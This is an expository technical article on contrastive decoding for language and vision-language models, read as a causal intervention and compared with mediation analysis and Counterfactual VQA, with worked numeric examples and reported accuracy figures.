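# Contrastive decoding read as a causal intervention on what a language model knows

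## Contrastive decoding and causal effects: the basics

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for choosing a language model's next word. At each step, the method scores every possible next word twice, using either two models or one model under two conditions, and subtracts one set of scores from the other. This requires a second computation but no retraining. The name dates from 2022, when researchers used the subtraction to make machine-written text less repetitive. Others soon used it to reduce hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or that the model's input does not support.

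The difference between the two sets of scores can also be read as a causal effect. If the two computations differ only in that one includes an image, the difference in scores is the effect of the image on the model's output, much like the effect of a drug measured in a trial. Statisticians have exact definitions for such effects. Descriptions of contrastive decoding often also treat the difference as what the model knows, but that claim needs a separate argument.

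### How a model arrives at its next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unicorn" may consist of "unic" and "orn"). Given some text, it scores every token that might come next. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes how. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of transformer layers then reworks these vectors in turn; LLaMA-7B, an early open model that the paper examines, has 32 layers. Finally, the vocabulary head converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. One complete run through the stack is called a forward pass.

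Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token has the same denominator, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between two logits:

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = z_A - z_B$$

The margin of A over B is the difference between their logits, which equals the log-odds between them. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at a margin of 1, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change any margin or probability, so contrastive decoding gives the same result whether a paper writes it with logits or log-probabilities.

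Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Neither rule does well over long passages. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, observed that searching for the most likely continuation gives short, repetitive text, while sampled text drifts off topic as unlucky draws accumulate.

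### The pure difference and the plausibility constraint

Small models repeat themselves and wander more than large ones do, and Li and colleagues made use of that. They ran a large model, the "expert", beside a small one from the same family, the "amateur", and ranked tokens by the difference in log-probability. The main pass is the one whose output the method should improve, and the reference pass is the one it subtracts. In those terms the score is

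$$\text{score}(w) = \log p_{\text{main}}(w) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(w)$$

In the paper's leading example, the large model puts much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", words that the text already contains, and only 0.1 on the correct continuation, "1961". After the subtraction, "1961" ranks first.

The difference is a poor guide on its own, though. In the same example, the large model gives the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gives it eight in a hundred trillion. Both probabilities are negligible, but the difference of their logarithms is 10.6, far above the contrast for any sensible candidate. The opposite failure happens with easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the correct token gets a contrast of only 0.0006 and ranks below bad continuations.

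Li and colleagues therefore let the main pass decide which tokens are eligible at all. This is the plausibility constraint:

$$V_{\text{head}} = \{\, w : p_{\text{main}}(w) \ge \beta \, \max_v p_{\text{main}}(v) \,\}$$

They set the threshold $\beta$ to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the probability of the main pass's most likely token. "1961" passes and "NetMessage" falls far short. When the most likely token has a probability above $1/(1+\beta)$, or about 0.91, as "unicorn" does, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of its probability. It is then the only candidate left, so the subtraction cannot change the outcome.

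### Adding the contrast to the main pass

Many later methods keep the main pass's own score and only adjust it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, multiplied the main pass's probability by the ratio of the two probabilities, raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto p_{\text{main}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{main}}(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Take logarithms, write $m_w$ and $r_w$ for the token's logits in the main and the reference pass, and the score becomes $(1+\alpha)\,m_w - \alpha\, r_w$. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

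$$(1+\alpha)\,m_w - \alpha\, r_w = m_w + \alpha\,(m_w - r_w)$$

The right-hand side is the main pass plus $\alpha$ times the contrast, $m_w - r_w$. The number $\alpha$ is the strength. At zero strength the formula reduces to ordinary decoding. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked out the other extreme: as the strength grows without limit, all the probability collapses onto the token with the highest ratio, which is the objective Li and colleagues began with. They also explained the leading $1+\alpha$. It keeps the overall scale of the scores steady when the strength changes, so that the strength and the randomness of sampling stay separate controls. (The letters swap from paper to paper. For Li and colleagues $\alpha$ is the plausibility threshold, and O'Brien and Lewis write $\beta$ for the strength.)

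What matters for the answer is how the contrast treats two competing tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, write $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the contrasts of tokens A and B and show that the margin of A over B changes by

$$\alpha\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

A positive contrast for the right answer is therefore not enough. It has to be larger than the contrast for the wrong one.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a photograph of a black banana. The numbers here are invented. In the main pass, "yellow" scores 3.0 and "black" 2.5, so the model gets the colour wrong. In the reference pass, which uses a degraded copy of the photograph, "yellow" scores 2.8 and "black" 1.0. Subtracting the reference scores from the main scores gives contrasts of 0.2 and 1.5.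 At strength 1, these are added to the main scores to give 3.2 and 4.0, and the probability of "black" over "yellow" rises from 38% to 69%. But if the degraded photograph had produced 1.5 for "yellow" and 2.0 for "black", the same formula would have given 4.5 and 3.0, and the probability of "black" would have fallen to 18%.

### What can differ between the passes

The formulas don't specify how the reference pass should differ from the main one. Statisticians would call this difference the treatment. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried various treatments on models that are now several generations old.

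Shi and colleagues varied the prompt. They gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model still answered "Two", in part because its training data were out of date. Their reference pass uses the question without the document.

Chuang and colleagues needed only one model and one prompt. They applied the vocabulary head to both an earlier layer and the last one, then subtracted the earlier layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's. In their illustration, "Seattle" has roughly the same probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the higher layers. At each token, the method picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. Its score is the pure log-ratio with the plausibility constraint.

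For models that also take images, Leng and colleagues added random noise to the picture. As the noise increased, the model became less likely to call a black banana "black" and more likely to call it "yellow" or "green". This is the language prior, the answer a model favours based on the wording alone. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) left the picture intact and put a misleading role before the instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". With that prefix, the model named more objects that were absent from the picture but often appear alongside those in it.

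Wang and colleagues write their score as $m_w - \lambda r_w$, without the leading $1+\alpha$. For $\lambda$ below 1, this is the same method in another notation, because the score equals $(1-\lambda)[(1+\alpha)m_w - \alpha r_w]$ with contrast strength $\alpha = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. For example, $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to a strength of 1 with all the scores halved.

| Reference pass | What differs between the passes | What the authors hope to remove |
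|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (Li and colleagues) | The model, for example 13 billion parameters against 125 million | Repetition, topic drift and self-contradiction |
| Earlier layer (Chuang and colleagues) | The depth at which the vocabulary head reads the vectors | Guesses that are linguistically plausible but less factual |
| Missing passage (Shi and colleagues) | Whether the prompt contains the document | The model's prior knowledge, where it conflicts with the document |
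| Noised image (Leng and colleagues) | Random noise on the picture | Language priors, and biases from unbalanced training data |
| Misleading instruction (Wang and colleagues) | A role prefix before the instruction | Hallucinated objects that the prefix makes more likely |

The arithmetic has stayed in use longer than the models it was first applied to. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, use one $(1+\alpha)$ equation to describe three methods: the noised image, the misleading instruction, and a method that keeps only the least informative parts of the image. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, note that the arithmetic has been independently rediscovered several times, in fields that include toxicity control and image generation. In their own work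 the treatment is finetuning, and they subtract a base model from its finetuned copy to read out what the finetuning taught.

### Interventions, potential outcomes and total effects

Suppose Maria drinks a cup of coffee at nine in the evening and falls asleep at one. Without the coffee, she would have fallen asleep at half past eleven. These two times are her potential outcomes, one for each value of the treatment. The total effect of the coffee on Maria that evening is the difference between them, an hour and a half.

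An intervention sets the treatment from outside, whereas in observational data Maria chooses which evenings to drink coffee. She may drink it mostly before deadlines, which would keep her up anyway, so comparing her coffee evenings with her other evenings would count the deadlines' effect as the coffee's. The effect is "total" because everything downstream of the coffee is free to change. The caffeine keeps her awake, and because she feels alert she also starts a film. Both routes count towards the hour and a half, and separating them requires definitions of direct and indirect effects.

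Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, supplies the notation. $Y_x(u)$ is the value that the outcome $Y$ would take for unit $u$ if an intervention, written $do(X=x)$, set the treatment $X$ to $x$. A unit is one particular case, such as Maria on that evening. For a treatment that is either on (1) or off (0), the total effect on the unit is

$$TE(u) = Y_1(u) - Y_0(u)$$

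We can never observe both terms, because Maria either drank the coffee that evening or did not. Her bedtime in the other case remains a guess. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised trials get around it with averages. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so comparing their average outcomes gives an effect for the population, though not for any one person.

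### Two forward passes as two potential outcomes

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated an edit to a language model's input as an intervention. They pointed out that the fundamental problem of causal inference then disappears, because one can observe the model's output under any intervention. They gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and compared two continuations. "He" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The two ratios are potential outcomes of the same unit, and both are observed. Vig and colleagues express the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which is 92.6 in this case. Measured as a margin, the same edit raises the log-odds of "he" over "she" by about 4.5.

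The causal reading of contrastive decoding applies this idea to the reference pass. Let the outcome $Y$ be the margin of answer A over answer B. Let the treatment be on in the main pass and off in the reference pass, and let the unit $u$ be everything that the passes share, namely the weights, the question and the text so far. Substituting into the formula from Chen and colleagues, the margin after contrastive decoding is

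$$Y_1(u) + \alpha\,[\,Y_1(u) - Y_0(u)\,]$$

The bracket is the total effect of the treatment on the margin. For the banana in the first set of numbers, the margin of "black" over "yellow" is −0.5 with the clean photograph and −1.8 with the degraded one. The clean photograph therefore raises the margin by 1.3, and a strength of 1 adds that 1.3 a second time, which brings the margin to 0.8. The plausibility constraint only limits which tokens the decoder may choose and is not part of the effect. Because the text so far is the same in both passes, the bracket gives the effect on the next token only and doesn't account for how earlier tokens might have differed.

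*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) presents the formula for the noised image alongside an older visual question answering method, which subtracts logits with the explicit aim of estimating a causal effect. More specifically, the older method's term for this difference is a total indirect effect. Whether that term fits depends on what the reference pass holds fixed.

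*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) sets a model's visual features to zero and writes the step as $do(V=\mathbf{0})$. For one model, one prompt and one token, the difference between the passes with and without those features is, by definition, the effect of zeroing them. Yet the paper calls the contrast "diagnostic, not causal", because it estimates no formal causal parameter and does not depend on the usual assumptions of causal inference, such as exchangeability (that treated and untreated groups are alike). Researchers need exchangeability when they must infer a missing outcome from other people or other days, but here no outcome is missing. The paper's caution is appropriate for larger claims, such as that the contrast shows why models hallucinate.

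The causal reading also requires that the two passes differ in only one thing. Deleting a document from one prompt comes close to meeting this condition. Two models of different sizes differ in every weight, so it is less clear which single difference the subtraction measures the effect of.

### Why an effect is not yet a measure of knowledge

The usual explanation of contrastive decoding claims more than the causal one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), subtracting the weak model removes a generic signal, "leaving the expert's distinctive knowledge and reasoning". On this view, the subtraction is like filtering noise out of a recording.

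However, the subtraction also cancels knowledge that both passes share. Li and colleagues' two models could both complete "unicorn" almost without fail, so the contrast was close to zero. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) named this fault "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. In their example, the clues in a question point to bees, and a tiny model and a large one both find the answer. But the large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rare word that the tiny model scores very low. The subtraction then ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates do not fit the clues. The plausibility constraint reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a wrong answer can be plausible enough to pass.

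The fault shows up in test scores. When O'Brien and Lewis tried contrastive decoding on factual recall, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA and from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA. They checked by hand 100 TriviaQA answers marked wrong from each method and found that about half were right, so both TriviaQA scores are too low. The gap is about the same in their corrected estimates, 85.8 without the contrast and 83.7 with it. The same paper reports gains in step-by-step mathematical reasoning, so it is hard to attribute the loss to a badly chosen setting. The loss is small, but if the contrast measured knowledge, adding more of it should not make recall worse.

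Another problem is that the methods put knowledge on opposite sides of the subtraction. Chuang and colleagues want to amplify parametric knowledge, the information stored in the model's weights, while Shi and colleagues want to remove it because it competes with the document in the prompt. The arithmetic is nearly the same in both cases, so the treatment and what is known about it must determine whether the contrast is a signal of stored facts or of faithful reading.

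The size of an effect also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. In one of the test sets that Shi and colleagues used, the correct answer in each document is replaced with a random name, and a model scores a point when it repeats the false name. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the contrast. Shi and colleagues count this as a success because they measure faithfulness to the document, and it shows that a false passage can have a large effect. Brzozowski and colleagues got a similar result from training. Their finetuned models had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, and contrasting these models with the base model recovered drug names and vote counts from those documents word for word. The contrast also produced the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert that the model kept reusing when it wrote the documents.

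The doubts are stronger for images, where Bendre and colleagues find that the contrast is almost unrelated to whether the model is hallucinating. Part of the difficulty is that the total effect, given by the bracket in the formula, includes everything the noise changes. Noise on the photograph hides the colour of the banana, but it may also make the model less certain in general, or shift it towards words that suit a bad photograph. If the total effect in favour of "black" is 1.3, all of it or only part of it could come from the model's use of the colour, and we can't tell which from the two passes alone.

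## Direct and indirect effects, and how one is subtracted from the total

The film that Maria started after her evening coffee is a mediator, a variable through which a treatment acts on an outcome. To work out how much of her hour and a half of lost sleep came through the film, we need to know when she would have fallen asleep on two hypothetical evenings. Suppose that with the coffee but no film, she would have fallen asleep at 12:15 a.m., and that with the film but no coffee, she would have dozed off watching it at 11:50 p.m.

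### Four effects and their names

Let $M_1$ be the value that the mediator takes when the treatment is on, and $M_0$ its value when the treatment is off. Maria watches the film only if she has had coffee, so $M_1$ is "film" and $M_0$ is "no film". The outcome $Y$ now needs two subscripts, one for the treatment and one for the mediator. The total effect is

$$TE = Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}$$

This equals $Y_1 - Y_0$, because a mediator that nobody interferes with takes whatever value results from the treatment. For Maria, the difference is 90 minutes.

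The natural direct effect is the change when the treatment comes on but the mediator keeps its untreated value:

$$NDE = Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}$$

For Maria this is 45 minutes, from half past eleven to a quarter past twelve. The natural indirect effect leaves the treatment off and moves only the mediator:

$$NIE = Y_{0,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}$$

That gives 20 minutes. The total indirect effect is what remains of the total after one subtracts the natural direct effect:

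$$TIE = TE - NDE = Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{1,M_0}$$

The untreated outcome, $Y_{0,M_0}$, appears in both terms and cancels. Maria's total indirect effect is 45 minutes, the difference the film makes on an evening when she has had coffee.

These definitions come from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effects through an intermediate variable. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, credit that paper with introducing the natural direct effect, also known as the pure direct effect. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding*, also trace the total indirect effect to it. In 2001, Pearl introduced the term "natural" and gave general formulas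 that don't assume a linear model.

The word "natural" distinguishes these effects from a controlled direct effect, for which the researcher fixes the mediator at a chosen level. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. Without the treatment this patient takes no aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor gave the patient aspirin regardless, the treatment would help, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. The size of a direct effect therefore depends on the level at which the mediator is held.

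The names of these effects vary between papers, so anyone comparing papers has to check the subscripts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) defines the "natural indirect effect" as $Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{1,M_0}$, which is the total indirect effect here, and calls Pearl's natural indirect effect the "pure indirect effect".

In medicine, the difficult term is $Y_{1,M_0}$, which combines the treatment with the mediator's untreated value. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person spends one period on the treatment and another off it, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial controls Maria's coffee, but she still makes her own choice about the film. In a computer program, an engineer can set the treatment and the mediator separately if the program has a part that corresponds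 to the mediator.

### Why there are two indirect effects

The film costs Maria 45 minutes of sleep if she has had coffee and 20 if she hasn't. The 25-minute gap is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Subtracting one definition from the other gives it in general:

$$TIE - NIE = Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_1} + Y_{0,M_0}$$

Gao and colleagues call this quantity the natural mediated interaction. It can be negative, in which case the total indirect effect is the smaller of the two indirect effects. If it is zero, the two are equal, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. It is always zero in a linear model without interaction terms.

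With an interaction, the total still splits exactly, but only if one of the two parts includes the interaction. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect of turning the treatment on minus the natural indirect effect of turning it off. The total indirect effect is therefore the loss when the treatment stays on but the mediator returns to its untreated value. If somebody had unplugged Maria's television after the coffee, she would have got back 45 minutes.

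The natural indirect effect measures how much the mediator could achieve by itself, whereas the total indirect effect measures how much of the outcome would be lost without the mediator's response. The first can be zero even when the second is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the patient recovers. By the formula above, the total indirect effect is the entire recovery, and all of it is interaction.

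### A model with a separate branch for each route

The best-known use of the total indirect effect in machine learning is in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about pictures. Models of the time often answered without relying much on the picture. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) note in *Counterfactual VQA* that, on an early dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was correct about 40% of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct about 90% of the time.

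Niu and colleagues start from a causal graph with four nodes: the question $Q$, the image $V$, the answer $A$, and "multi-modal knowledge" $K$, which is what the model extracts from the question and image together. Arrows run from $Q$ and $V$ to $K$, and from $Q$, $V$ and $K$ to $A$. They treat $K$ as the mediator and the direct arrow from $Q$ to $A$ as the source of language bias. Although $K$ is called knowledge, the information in it need not be true.

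They then build a model to match, with a separate neural network for each arrow that enters the answer. A question-only branch gives every candidate answer a score $z_q$, a vision-only branch gives $z_v$, and a vision-language branch gives $z_k$. A fusion rule $h$ combines the three. The more successful of their two rules, SUM, is

$$h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model doesn't write its answer token by token, as a language model does. It picks one from a fixed list.

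The model is trained so that the fused score, the question-only score and the vision-only score each predict the right answer. The question-only branch never receives the picture, so it can only learn the language prior, meaning which answers usually go with which wording.

To compute an effect, the model also needs a score for "no input", and a neural network can't process an input that doesn't exist. Niu and colleagues replace the output of a switched-off branch with a learned constant $c$, the same for every answer, so that a missing input amounts to a blind guess. For the vision-language branch the rule is

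$$Z_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if the question and the image are both present} \\ c & \text{if either is missing} \end{cases}$$

They fit $c$ separately from the rest of the model so that the distribution given only the question is about as sharp as the full distribution.

The model can now answer. It first combines all three branches in the ordinary way. Next it keeps the question-only score but puts $c$ in place of the other two, which shows what it would answer from the wording alone. It subtracts the second result from the first and chooses the answer with the largest difference:

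$$TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, c, c)$$

The total effect is $h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(c,c,c)$, and the direct effect of the question is $h(z_q,c,c) - h(c,c,c)$. When we subtract the direct effect from the total, $h(c,c,c)$ cancels, as it did for Maria.

The total effect switches on the question and the image together, whereas the direct effect switches on only the question. The difference therefore includes the image's own arrow to the answer, which does not pass through $K$, so it fits the textbook definition of a total indirect effect only loosely. Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, object to including this arrow because they found that the method sometimes names a prominent object in the picture when the question calls for a number or a yes or no. Niu and colleagues also tried a simpler graph without the arrow, which makes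 the difference a true total indirect effect, and the accuracy was nearly the same (54.5% against 55.1%).

### Why the question stays in both terms

The method could have used the natural indirect effect instead, by switching the question-only branch off in both terms. Niu and colleagues divide the language prior into harmful bias, such as the assumption that bananas are yellow, and useful context, such as the way the words "what color" narrow the answer down to colours. They decided against the natural indirect effect because they argue that discarding the question-only branch loses both.

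RUBi, an earlier method, does exactly that. It trains with a question-only branch, multiplies the two scores to get $z_k\,\sigma(z_q)$, and uses $z_k$ alone at test time. Niu and colleagues show that ranking answers by $z_k$ is the same as ranking them by the natural indirect effect. The total indirect effect for the same fusion rule is

$$(z_k - c)\,\sigma(z_q)$$

The question still acts as a multiplier. If the question is "What color are the bananas?", the question-only branch gives "yes" a very low score, so $\sigma(z_q)$ is close to zero and any lead "yes" has in the other branch shrinks to almost nothing. With this change, RUBi's accuracy on the main test set rose from 47.1% to 54.7%. The paper's sample answers fit this explanation. When asked whether something was large or small, RUBi tended to answer yes or no, while the new method chose a size. But these are a few selected examples,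 so they can't show how often this happens.

The argument depends on the multiplication. If the fusion rule simply added the scores, $z_q + z_k$, switching $K$ off would change the result by $z_k - c$ whether the question-only branch was on or off. The interaction would be zero, the two indirect effects would be identical, and keeping the question in place would preserve nothing, although some context would survive inside $z_k$ because the vision-language branch also reads the question. The subtraction therefore removes the whole direct effect of the question, without separating the harmful and useful parts of the prior. Context survives only to the extent that the question changes how much the visual information counts. SUM has such an interaction despite its name, because it takes $\log\sigma$ of the sum, so the amount of interaction depends on the scale of the scores.

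### Green bananas

A model sees a photograph of green bananas and has to say what colour they are. To make the effects easier to compare, the table uses only the margin of "green" over "yellow". The values are invented, and the table leaves out the vision-only branch. "Visual knowledge on" means $K$ has the value it takes when the model receives both the photograph and the question.

| Margin of "green" over "yellow" | Visual knowledge off | Visual knowledge on |
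|---|---|---|
| Question-only branch off | 0 | +1 |
| Question-only branch on | −2 | −0.5 |

In the bottom right corner, where everything is on, the model still prefers "yellow", and "green" has a probability of 38% between the two. The four effects on the margin are:

- total effect: $-0.5 - 0 = -0.5$
- natural direct effect of the question: $-2 - 0 = -2$
- total indirect effect: $-0.5 - (-2) = +1.5$
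- natural indirect effect: $+1 - 0 = +1$

The interaction is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, so the visual knowledge moves the margin further when the question is on than when it is off.

The total effect is small because the wording pulls the model strongly towards "yellow" and the visual knowledge pulls it back almost as strongly. Counterfactual VQA ranks answers by the total indirect effect alone, so it chooses "green" by a margin of 1.5.

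Contrastive decoding would add the difference to the original margin instead of replacing it. If its reference pass gave the −2 in the table, the margin at strength $\alpha$ would be

$$-0.5 + 1.5\alpha$$

The answer changes from "yellow" to "green" once the strength is above one third. At a strength of 1 the margin is +1, and "green" has a probability of 73%. With the natural indirect effect as the contrast, the strength would have to exceed one half.

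Subtracting the direct effect can also remove nearly all the useful context that the wording provides. Suppose a third candidate, "yes", trails "green" by 6 on the wording alone and by 6.2 with the photograph. The total indirect effect on this margin is only 0.2, so a ranking by that effect makes "yes" almost as good an answer as "green". Contrastive decoding keeps the context because it adds the 0.2 to the main pass's lead of 6.2, and the plausibility constraint excludes "yes" in any case.

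### How much accuracy the subtraction adds

Niu and colleagues tested the method mainly on VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A model that has only memorised that bananas are yellow does badly on it. With SUM fusion and the S-MRL base model, the method reached 55.05% accuracy, compared with a published 38.46% for S-MRL alone.

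An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The paper's ablation splits the gain into two steps and uses the paper's own rerun of the base model, which scored slightly lower than the published figure.

| Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.09 | 41.39 | 12.46 | 41.60 |
| Trained with all branches, tested with the vision-language branch alone | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
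| The same model, tested with the total indirect effect | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

About 11 of the 18 points come from training the model alongside the extra branches, before any subtraction. This is plausibly because the question-only branch learns to predict from the wording, so training puts less pressure on the vision-language branch to do the same. Subtracting the direct effect adds the remaining 7 points. Since the middle row ranks answers as the natural indirect effect would, those 7 points also measure what the method gains by keeping the question in place. Contrastive decoding does not train extra branches, so it resembles only the subtraction step.

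Most of the improvement is in yes/no questions, where moving away from one answer means moving towards the other. VQA-CP is also a weak test of whether a model uses the picture, because any method that counteracts the training prior benefits from how the dataset is built. On VQA v2, whose answers are not rearranged in this way, the method lowered S-MRL from 63.1% to 60.9% and left another base model, UpDn, at about 63.5%.

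The subtraction barely improved accuracy on counting questions. Vosoughi and colleagues later raised it from 21.5% to 59.1% with the same base model, which brought overall accuracy to 60.3%. Their stated inference formula subtracts the same two quantities as Niu and colleagues' formula, but they fuse the branches by a different rule. Two models that both answer by "the total indirect effect" can therefore differ widely in accuracy, because the effect depends on the model and its fusion rule.

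### The value that stands for no input

In another ablation, Niu and colleagues varied the constant $c$. They compared one value shared by all answers with values that follow each answer's frequency in the training set, and with a separate value learned for each answer without any constraint. They also tried a second fusion rule, Harmonic, which multiplies the branch scores.

| Value for a missing input | SUM, all (%) | SUM, yes/no (%) | SUM, number (%) | Harmonic, all (%) |
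|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every answer | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 51.27 |
| Training-set frequencies | 38.06 | 41.43 | 14.90 | 46.29 |
| Free value for each answer | 27.52 | 28.00 | 37.88 | 31.27 |

With SUM fusion, the choice of blank determines whether the method scores 17 points above the base model or 11 points below it. Niu and colleagues suggest that the shared value gives a "safe" estimate of the direct effect. The arithmetic supports this, because a constant that differs between "green" and "yellow" changes their margin regardless of the photograph, while a shared constant cannot by itself favour either answer. The free values did best on counting questions, however, and the paper does not explain why.

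Even a shared constant $c$ affects the result, because it sets how much of the prior the subtraction removes. Under SUM, the question-only scenario gives an answer the score $\log\sigma(z_q + 2c)$. If $c$ is very large, this score is close to 0 for every answer, so subtracting it doesn't change the margin between any two answers. If $c$ is very negative, the correction is strongest, because $\log\sigma(x)$ is almost equal to $x$ for very negative $x$, and the margin between two answers approaches the full difference in their question-only scores. Niu and colleagues conclude that the correction disappears in this case too, since every score goes to minus infinity. It disappears only if the software replaces all the extreme scores with one fixed number, as the paper does in its calculation.

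The same choice arises in other fields. *CausalRec* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to online shopping, where someone looking for a white cotton T-shirt may click on white T-shirts of every material. It subtracts the direct effect of an item's appearance from the total effect, using a null or average value for "no treatment". Because an effect always compares two conditions, someone has to choose the numbers that represent "no picture" or "no appearance" before the effect is defined.

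### From three branches to one generative model

*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* applies the formula to current systems, on the grounds that a large vision-language model is a general VQA model. It writes the total indirect effect as $Z(q,v,k) - Z(q,v^*,k^*)$, where $v^*$ and $k^*$ are dummy features that do not depend on the input. The paper also presents a noised-image formula alongside this one, in which $v^*$ comes from the noised image and there is no $k^*$. Whether the two subtractions measure the same thing depends on the missing $k^*$ term.

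The derivation takes a few lines. Let $K(q,v)$ be whatever the model computes from the question and the image together, and write $\varnothing$ for a missing image. Rerunning a generative model without the image leaves every internal variable free to respond, so $K$ takes the value $K(q,\varnothing)$. The contrast is

$$C = Z(q, v, K(q,v)) - Z(q, \varnothing, K(q,\varnothing))$$

This is the total effect of the image with the question fixed. Counterfactual VQA subtracts a different second term, in which the multimodal path is switched off:

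$$TIE = Z(q, v, K(q,v)) - Z(q, \varnothing, k^*)$$

Subtracting one line from the other leaves

$$TIE - C = Z(q, \varnothing, K(q,\varnothing)) - Z(q, \varnothing, k^*)$$

The right-hand side is what the multimodal path contributes when there is no image. If this contribution is zero, the two subtractions agree. If it is the same for every answer, they still agree on the margin between any two answers.

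In Counterfactual VQA the path is inert by construction, because the vision-language branch outputs $c$ whenever either input is missing. Removing the image is therefore the same operation as switching off the mediator. A transformer that accepts pictures has no such rule and no separate question-only branch. Its layers process image and word vectors together, and they still process the words when the image vectors are removed. The wording therefore affects the answer through the same layers that would otherwise combine it with the picture. When Leng and colleagues added noise to the picture of the black banana, the model moved towards "yellow" and "green", which an inert path could not have caused by itself.

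The banana example shows how large the gap can be. With the multimodal path switched off, the question alone gave a margin of −2. Suppose that a generative model, rerun without the photograph, relies more heavily on what is typical of bananas and gives −2.6. The contrast is then 2.1 instead of 1.5, and the answer changes to "green" at a strength of about 0.24. If removing the photograph makes the model less confident instead, the margin might be −1.2. The contrast is then only 0.7, and the strength has to exceed 0.71 to change the answer. The main pass and the total indirect effect are the same in both cases.

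The accuracy figures for Counterfactual VQA are therefore poor evidence for contrastive decoding. They came from a model with specially trained branches, and they fell sharply when the researchers changed the constant that stood in for a missing image. A generative model has no such fitted constant. Its reference is whatever the network computes without an image, and the ablation gives little reason to expect an arbitrary reference to work as well as a carefully chosen one.

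The two effects can also be distinguished in generative models. *See or Guess* (2024), a paper on image captioning, defines the total effect as the change in the output when an altered image replaces the original and everything else responds. Its natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it takes under the altered image. Two ordinary forward passes give only the total effect, because computing a direct effect requires a pass that combines the original image with a mediator value from the altered one. Likewise, when Shi and colleagues delete a document from the prompt, their contrast gives the total effect of the document with the question fixed.

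One could keep the name "total indirect effect" by making the image the treatment and the entire network the mediator. The image affects the answer only through the network, so its direct effect is zero and its total indirect effect equals its total effect. The name is then correct, but Counterfactual VQA used the subtraction to remove the question's direct effect, and here the subtraction does not remove it.

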